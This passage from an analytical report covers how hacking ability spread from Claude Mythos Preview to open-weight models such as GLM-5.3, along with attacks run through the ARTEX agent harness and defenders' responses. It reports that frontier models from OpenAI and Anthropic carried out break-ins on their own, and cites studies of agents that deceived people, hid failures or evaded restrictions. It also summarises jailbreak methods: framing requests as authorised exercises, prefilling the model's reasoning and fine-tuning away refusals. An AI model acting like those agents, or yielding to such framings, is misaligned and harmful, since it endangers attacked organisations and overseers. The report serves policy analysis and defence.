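Alibaba could have made its decision for commercial reasons, without any concern for safety. It had already made some earlier Qwen models available only through its own interface, where it can charge for every use. For Tencent and Moonshot, commercial and regulatory motives are hard to separate. The draft rules could restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad, so a company that wants foreign customers has a reason to make its model look less useful as a weapon.

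Reputation probably matters too. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A company selling to foreign businesses wouldn't want that publicity. Some of the people involved also seem worried about the harm itself. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. He used to work at OpenAI, so employees who change jobs may spread safety concerns along with technical knowledge.

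There is much less evidence that liability played a part. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits against AI companies, but they concern suicides and harm to children, where the user and the product are easy to identify. The victim of a hacker who ran a downloaded model on a private server would find it harder to sue the company that trained the model.

The motive affects how far the restraint will go. If the restraint comes mostly from Beijing, it will cover the dangers Beijing cares about and could end when policy changes. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. The October proposal adds hacking. Biology would be a useful test of motive, because a company acting on its own judgment might hold back dangerous biological abilities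 before any official asked.

The Chinese companies could draw on local safety research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers risks such as hacking and models that copy themselves, and tests ways to reduce them. So a shortage of expertise in China doesn't explain why DeepSeek hasn't published a safety framework.

### Does competition make the leaders careless?

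If rivals can make a leader less careful, the spread of AI capabilities adds danger even when every newcomer behaves well. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts that a leader will be less careful when it knows its lead is small.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 looks a lot like the model. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

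Others have moved in the same direction. According to the safety index's reviewers, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier commitment to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. Each company's precautions therefore depend on those of its competitors, and if one developer refuses to take any, the others can all cite that as a reason to take fewer.

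There is a reasonable case for such conditions. If the most careful company stops while the others continue, it gives up its influence, and a less careful company sets the pace. Anthropic might also have broken the old pledge under pressure, in which case the new text is only more honest. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, is harsher, saying on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That seems too strong, because withdrawing a promise to pause isn't the same as planning an unsafe release. But the withdrawal does remove a commitment that employees and the public could have held the company to.

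Even the commitments that remain are open to dispute. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of visual reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. No independent body settles such disputes before a release.

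After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

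The pauses suggest that competition doesn't always override caution. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. In August and September, each paused without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic made other costly decisions too. It gave up a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't allow unrestricted use of its model, and it kept Mythos Preview out of general release.

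Still, these were smaller steps than the pledge Anthropic had dropped. The pledge was meant to stop development before a dangerous model did any harm, whereas the pauses followed attacks on real organisations. The August pauses covered only some kinds of training and lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after lifting the hold on its largest run. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to restart. A visible failure can apparently make companies pause for a while despite competition, but that helps less with a danger whose first failure is a catastrophe.

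### What care seems to depend on

The top three companies in the safety index are all at or near the frontier, American-owned, rich and mostly closed. Nine companies are too few to show which of these features matters, though a few cases rule out the simplest explanations.

- **Order of arrival.** Anthropic was founded in 2021, two years after Z.ai and six years after OpenAI, and has the highest score. Meta started early and scores half as much.
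- **Country.** American companies average 1.78 and Chinese ones 0.74. Without the top three, the American average falls to 0.99, and that covers only Meta and xAI.
- **Release model.** Z.ai and DeepSeek both publish the weights of their main models, and Z.ai scores almost twice as much. xAI keeps Grok 4.5 closed and scores less than Z.ai.
- **Resources.** Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and still scores above xAI, which has far more money to spend.

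The founders' motives may matter more than any of these factors. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with people who took the dangers of very advanced AI seriously, and they hired others who did. If so, the first developers were careful partly by historical accident, and there is no reason to expect later developers to share their concern. Outside pressure may partly make up for a lack of concern, as it seems to have done in China.

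Very few developers have been independently assessed. The safety index covers nine companies, chosen mainly from a public ranking of models in April, so it omits Moonshot and Tencent, two of the companies that held back in the autumn. FAR.AI's jailbreak comparison covered four models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published policy, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Some later developers outside the United States therefore have such policies, but having one doesn't show that a company follows it.

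None of these lists covers the thousands of people and companies that fine-tune released models. This omission matters because the least careful developer can account for most of the total danger when risks are uneven. Tencent's precautions with Hy4 do not limit a DeepSeek model already on someone else's server. Premise 3 holds if even a few of the many developers that gain a capability are careless, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI already have failing grades.

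## What happened when advanced hacking ability became freely available?

In April 2026, only Anthropic and the organisations it chose could use an AI model that built sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that did almost as well on some of the same tests. The following months provide the closest thing yet to a real test of the argument, at least for misuse.

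### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is often the hard part, because modern programs have several layers of protection and an attacker may need to combine a few flaws to get past them. Fasano and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits entirely without human help.

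Anthropic kept the model out of general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the software's maintainers have since fixed, or how many of them attackers would have found on their own.

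Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, later collected some of that month's warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made the narrower forecast that attackers would exploit more publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched.

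Others thought people were making too much of Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and reported a claim by the security company Aisle that its own AI agents did better in several tests. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals had more to gain from a decent model they could run in private. He wrote that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any one task, so a model that helped with many tasks could change it more than one that excelled at writing exploits. A July column in Lawfare called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

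### Z.ai releases GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios, the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, the test based on Google's V8 engine.

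Only selected security partners could use the model during the two weeks before Z.ai published the weights. The licence allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model at 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's size. The model therefore needs much less hardware than Kimi K3, though still far more than a home computer has.

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. It justified publishing them by saying that defenders need good models too. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects. One defender, Hugging Face, had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

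CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, calling it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and putting it about four months behind the American frontier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That gap is at the short end of the range AISI had measured for GLM-5.2. CAISI's comparison included some American models that were available only to vetted users, so for attackers who couldn't pass the vetting, the practical gap was smaller than four months and may not have existed.

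Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of a program, in an internal Anthropic test | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

The ExploitBench result doesn't show which of the two models is better. If every attempt were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because 410 attempts at ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities would be ten at each, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The internal test gives better evidence of a jump between generations, because GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has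 Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero.

Anthropic's researchers then worked with GLM-5.3 on real software. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model worked for about a day, and the researcher spent less than an hour. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, including one in Chrome. This took eight hours, cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of the researcher's time. These figures exclude the years of experience that helped the researcher choose a promising target and recognise a good result.

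GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, in which GLM-5.3 found flaws in open-source code, relied partly on code the model had memorised. The model may therefore have recognised some flaws instead of discovering them, and memorisation could also have contributed to its high score on CyberGym.

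### How GLM-5.3's safeguards failed

GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's researchers openly asked for help with an attack. It complied 64% of the time when they described the work as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the start of its reasoning for it. A copy they had modified to weaken its refusals complied every time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) points out that these results come from three separate conditions, so they don't mean that the safeguards fail 100% of the time in ordinary use.

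The modification cost about $4,400 in computing time. It cut the refusal rate to between 2% and 12% on three standard collections of harmful requests and left most of the model's ability intact. An attacker wouldn't have to pay for this, because several developers published their own modified copies within days of the launch.

Anthropic reports that none of these methods worked on its Claude models with their safeguards on. As with CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, part of this difference comes from whether the weights are public, not from how well each company trained its model. Anthropic also had reasons to stress the danger, since it competes with Z.ai, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was calling for governments to test models like GLM-5.3. Its main findings still look sound because they broadly match CAISI's on ability, and Irregular, which also tested the model, saw no refusals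 of offensive tasks.

### From public fix to working attack

When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, they usually publish the corrected code before the new version reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the correction, work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version.

Suppose a fix reaches users *G* days after its publication and an attacker needs *A* days to turn it into an exploit. The attacker then has an opening of

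*G* − *A* days, if *G* is greater than *A*.

This has the same form as the high-risk period *S* − *D*. Suppose also that a browser's developers publish fixes at random times during the week, ship them in the next weekly update, and every user installs it at once. An attacker who needs two weeks to build an attack from a published fix is always too late. One who needs two days has an average of 1.8 days per fix to use the attack before the update, and one who needs half a day has 3 days. Faster attackers can cancel out much of the benefit of frequent updates. Real users often install updates late, which gives attackers more time.

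*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of how quickly GLM-5.3 could do this. Epoch AI gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each of the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model succeeded against all six, once in just 12 hours. Each time, it produced a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

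The $1,000 figure may understate what a first-time attacker would spend. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, or about $17,000 for each of six versions, and much of that went to early tests and building a realistic environment. A first-time attacker might have to pay a similar amount, although the cost would fall if attackers shared their tools.

The six successes were not fully independent either. For the most recent versions, a flaw from the patch gap wasn't enough, and GLM-5.3 had to combine it with a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder, so six out of six is probably a poor guide to how the model would do against the next six versions.

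GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 there too. This is consistent with Anthropic's $20.40 exploit, because a researcher chose two known flaws for that exploit and supplied information about them. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also note that keeping source code secret may not help for long, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn from Windows fixes by examining the finished program.

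No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers called the work a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Z.ai could have monitored for this on its own servers, so the loss of control that comes with publishing weights doesn't fully explain its weak protection.

Lambert points out that an attacker with a working exploit would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page before causing any harm. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

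### Black October

Between 16 and 23 October, researchers and software developers disclosed an unusual number of serious flaws, and people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows five of the incidents. CISA, in the table, is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| What was affected | When a fix or block arrived | Harm documented by the start of November |
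|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that runs most websites (two flaws, "PHP2Shell") | 21 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls in four countries |
| Brotli, which decompresses web data | 21 October | CISA lists attacks, but few details of any success are public |
| Plex, software for home media servers (four flaws) | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners; nobody has published a count |
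| GitLab, a platform for software developers | 21 October | None reported for this flaw |
| Security keys of eMudhra, which issued website certificates | 17 October | None reported |

AI clearly helped to find PHP2Shell, the most famous of these flaws. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, two groups discovered it. The AI company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models as part of an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software, and Google's security company Wiz used its own models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had built one. Hacktron doesn't say who found most of the other flaws. CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) reports that the GitLab flaw had gone unnoticed for 12 years. That would be consistent with a new, more powerful way of searching, but it doesn't prove that AI found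 the flaw.

The best-documented discovery came from defenders with closed or in-house models, and there is no evidence that a freely downloadable model started the wave. PHP2Shell is therefore weak evidence that the spread of hacking ability caused the trouble, and better evidence that defenders can create a dangerous period by finding flaws faster than people can repair them.

The repair of PHP was especially messy. Details of the attack leaked before a fix was ready, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which drew far more attention to them. Volunteers did much of the work on the fix. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the flaws were in PHP itself, so website owners couldn't protect themselves by changing their own code. Amazon's honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers do, caught someone trying the attack on 17 October, four days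 before the public announcement.

The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to CNews. Confirmed successes were much rarer. Wiz saw no complete attack succeed in its own data. The largest documented loss is the 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The security company Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

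One reason for the low success rate is that an attacker has to adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to each target. When Hacktron tested whether AI could do this, frontier models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, but the open-weight models it tried never succeeded. This is the clearest case in which the lag of a few months seems to have protected people, because defenders had time to patch while the models that anyone could download still couldn't do the hardest step. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

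AI also doesn't account for all of the attackers' speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks on publicly disclosed flaws that CrowdStrike studied came within 48 hours of disclosure. CrowdStrike says this pattern began before attackers had frontier AI to help them search for flaws.

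Much of the disruption fell on people whom nobody had successfully attacked. The developers of Alpine Linux couldn't rule out a break-in through an older GitLab flaw, so they rebuilt their server and reset every password. eMudhra decided to stop selling website certificates worldwide. A week after the PHP announcement, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet had fallen by about 67%, but nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one. Patching was even slower for products that contain PHP where users can't see it. On 28 October, the Dutch cybersecurity agency was still investigating 354 of the 757 products on its list.

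The name "Black October" makes the damage sound more unified than it was. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) notes that the online discussions mixed newly disclosed flaws with actual break-ins, including one that took place between April and July. A rise in published flaws doesn't show an equal rise in attacks, and some of it is good news because flaws have to be found before they can be fixed.

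### The attackers preferred cheaper models

Better evidence of harm comes from ARTEX, a tool that a Chinese developer published on GitHub in July as software for security tests. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, software that gives an AI model tools, a shared record of its findings and a planner that divides an attack among several agents. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects one.

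CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor companies among the targets. The attacks began on 17 October and lasted 11 days, and the agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model.

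Estimates of how many organisations the attackers breached depend on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations, under 5% of the targets. But it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had probably been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The higher figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike reports with only moderate confidence. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has some reason to favour the larger number, though it published the smaller one in its own report.

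The AI mainly added speed and breadth. A person can type up to about 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could run more than 1,500. A human still chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points, and the techniques were familiar. Against one part of the Greek government, the operator gave the agents keys that apparently still worked, taken from a 2022 copy of a mail server's records. A patient attacker could have used those keys without AI. But National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that a single operator could probably attack more targets at once than would be possible by hand.

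Other ARTEX attacks did measurable harm. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises an FBI alert of 13 November. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. A break-in at ConnectWise Cloud Backup gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer systems. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried out the South Korean attacks. If so, this matters for premise 2, because one person with a free tool and a cheap model did harm that usually takes a team, though it was nowhere near catastrophic.

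The FBI says attackers used DeepSeek's Flash models most. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they did not noticeably resist when attackers called the work a security test. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* had reported much the same in August. Researchers at the Taiwanese company TeamT5 told reporters they knew of no incident involving Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

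This complicates both sides' arguments about GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored zero on the tests where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, so most of the documented attacks don't seem to have needed Mythos-level ability. Saxe's prediction about decent, private models looks more accurate than the warnings about brilliant ones. But developers also can't assume a model is harmless just because it fails the hardest tests.

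It is less clear how much the open weights mattered. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, and Vapor Panda may have used that service. Other attackers stole access to AI services. Amazon found ARTEX agents that searched for companies' access keys and used the stolen keys to pay for more searching. Better monitoring by those services might have stopped at least some of these attacks.

ARTEX's developer could not recall it. The developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, more than a week before Vapor Panda's campaign began, but copies kept circulating and a paid version appeared. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, although part of that increase may come from closer monitoring.

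By late November, Microsoft had seen several state-backed Chinese and North Korean groups add ARTEX to their tools. One was Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American telephone companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) also reports that ARTEX does not conceal its activity, which stands out in a network's records because it comes in rapid bursts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones may be quieter. A Google researcher told iTnews that there was still no evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

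### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

On 6 October, before most of this was public, Lambert argued that the alarm about Mythos had been mistaken, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on the model by then. Lambert also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that cyberattacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump in risk.

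Lambert's argument is weakest where it uses what happened after August to infer what would have happened in April. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found over 10,000 flaws. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have started at the same time as defenders. A calm September might therefore mean that the head start worked, which is close to the opposite of Lambert's conclusion, or it might mean that the danger was never very great. We can't determine which from events after August, because nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have used.

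A month was also a short time to wait, because it takes time for attackers to adopt a new model and for investigators to notice. Someone running a private copy leaves no record with the developer, so the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. The ARTEX cases are unusual because investigators recovered the attackers' instructions and logs.

Lambert partly changed his mind on 30 October. He wrote that he largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it, and that he was not an expert in cybersecurity. He said he should have explained what he meant by "fine", because he expects an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to the people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thinks people are good at muddling through, and that open-weight models help to balance attack and defence.

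He had also challenged his opponents to accept a test of what he took to be their prediction, that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause unprecedented harm. By the end of November, no documented attack had come close to that. Wiblin's warning is hard to judge because it concerned criminals getting Mythos itself. Anthropic's warning gave no date and no measure of "severe", so a few more quiet months wouldn't refute it. Chmura's forecast has been the most accurate so far, and the attacks on Plex fit it almost exactly, because users had had more than two months to install the fix.

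On the evidence up to November, Lambert was more accurate than his critics about the size of the harm, but less accurate about its direction. Attacks increased, and much of the increase involved AI. Most of the increase came through ordinary weaknesses such as old keys, poor passwords and outdated software.

### Why other dangers may differ

This episode supports the argument's claims about speed and carelessness. A hacking capability that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell reached the public in less than five months, and the developer that released it used safeguards that were easy to remove. The episode gives little support to the claim about global catastrophe. Many people could use AI agents to attack others, and some did, but no single attack overwhelmed everyone else's defences. A stronger model could change that, since open-weight models still failed at Chrome and at adapting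 PHP2Shell.

Defenders also have advantages against hacking that they lack against biological threats. A developer can correct a program in days and send the correction to millions of machines, as the 67% fall in a week shows, while vaccines take far longer to develop, make and distribute. Damaged computer systems can be restored from backups, but deaths are permanent. Defenders in cyberspace also learn from hundreds of thousands of failed attempts, whereas the first serious attempt at an engineered pandemic might be the only warning.

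Other differences, however, make biological attacks less likely than hacking. Someone with a model and an internet connection can attack a foreign ministry the same afternoon, while making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. More people also have reason to steal data than to start a pandemic. The amount of harm hacking does over one autumn would therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a comparable biological capability spreads.

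The ARTEX attacks provide almost no evidence about misaligned AI, because the agents did what their operators wanted. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control. The most serious cases of misalignment so far, the summer's attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, involved frontier models and happened before the capability had spread.

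## Can defenders prepare before a dangerous capability spreads?

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and almost five months passed before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this kind of interval an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet.

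Toner would rather use the delay before dangerous models spread to prepare than rely on it lasting. She agrees with those who say the world must permanently stop the spread that some groups would attempt a massive attack and that a single success could be catastrophic. But a model needs a fixed level of ability to help a novice hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

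### How long is the buffer?

Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread a little and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Let *R* be the time defenders need to put protection in place, *F* the warning they get before the capability first appears, and *D* the diffusion lag, as before. The buffer lasts *F* + *D*, and people are exposed for

*R* − (*F* + *D*), if *R* is greater.

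With 12 months of work to do, a lag of 5 months and no warning, the exposure lasts 7 months. A forecast 6 months ahead would cut it to 1 month. If nobody notices the capability until 2 months after it appears, *F* is −2 and the exposure lasts 9 months.

Toner described a lag of "months or years". The 2026 measurements of four to seven months are at the short end of that range, which makes early warning more valuable. She also noted that the lag could vanish if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. ARTEX, the free software that turned cheap DeepSeek models into attack tools, was a modest example.

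### What has to happen in that time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper compares this to building flood defences, as opposed to cutting carbon emissions. It describes five steps that lead to harm: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and restricted releases act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three.

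| Type of measure | Attack on essential services | AI making high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the dangerous use harder or riskier | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Limits on automation until a system has proved trustworthy |
| Defence: stop the use from causing harm | AI that finds and fixes flaws; shared warnings | Human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers |
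| Remedy: limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Removing the system from its role; shared incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues describe preparation as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and checking whether it worked. Warnings can come from a developer reporting a large training run, from tests before release, from data on how businesses use AI, or from incidents. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. But knowing about a danger is often not enough to prompt action. In the extreme case of smoking, decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and serious measures against it.

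Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that preparation is delayed partly because the organisation that prepares bears the cost while everyone benefits, so each waits for the others. AI companies' safety frameworks describe what would make the company hold back a model, but include very little about how it would work with others if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans in advance, each listing the event that triggers it, the action to be taken and the resources set aside. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. Nobody has tried this, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

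### What tips the balance

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI depends partly on the cost of each attempted attack. Suppose a criminal group has $10,000, each attempt costs $100 and 2% of attempts succeed. The group can make 100 attempts and expect two break-ins. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the group can make 1,000 attempts. Even if better defences cut the success rate to a quarter of what it was, 0.5%, the group can expect five break-ins, which leaves victims worse off than before.

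Defenders gain most when one fix protects everybody quickly. They lose much of that advantage if they have many targets to protect and the attacker needs only one. A company that installs a fix on 99% of its 1,000 computers still leaves ten open to attack. The damage depends on what the attacker can reach from those ten, so dividing a network into separate parts can help as much as patching the last few machines.

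A better model helps defenders if they can use it to find and repair a weakness before an attacker finds it. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, so her measures include many that don't involve AI, such as training staff and planning for recovery.

### Software: quick to fix, slow to install

OpenAI clearly demonstrated the defender's advantage in October, when it ran a new model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used by Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that an ordinary user could reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible bugs in that code in 12 hours, then reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. They produced working exploits for 948 separate vulnerabilities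 and a patch for each.

Each exploit lets someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per vulnerability. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for one such exploit.

Repairs were much slower. When the scan and the manual analysis ended after 10 days, the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 of the 948, or about 6%. At that rate, the rest would take almost five more months. The rate may well rise, because OpenAI's researchers check every exploit and patch before sending it on, and they sent the most serious first. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats a claim that the owners had patched everything by 5 November. That is hard to reconcile with ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6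 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), which reports a day later that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings and was still working on other fixes.

A patched kernel also protects nobody until phone makers and server owners install it, and the slow patching of PHP in October showed how long that can take. During this patch gap, the repair can alert attackers to the flaw. By the end of the Linux scan, another 299 of the flaws were being reported and discussed in public. OpenAI expects that within a few years, models too weak to find a flaw may still be able to exploit it once it is disclosed.

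Defenders also can't rely on a single scan. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same system, had exploited only 166 vulnerabilities. A defender who fixed all of those would have left at least 782 for the next model to find, so defenders have to search and repair again with each new generation of AI. These results are OpenAI's own, and there has been little independent verification, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

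In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AI to write code without some of today's common flaws and to prove mathematically that important programs are secure. He also describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, clicking through the settings itself. In a mock power plant, the security firm Dragos found that OpenAI's newest hacking model could uncover unknown flaws in software that helps engineers manage the devices that trip circuit breakers. A power company has to be more careful about fixing such flaws than Brockman was with his website, because an untested fix could itself cut off the power.

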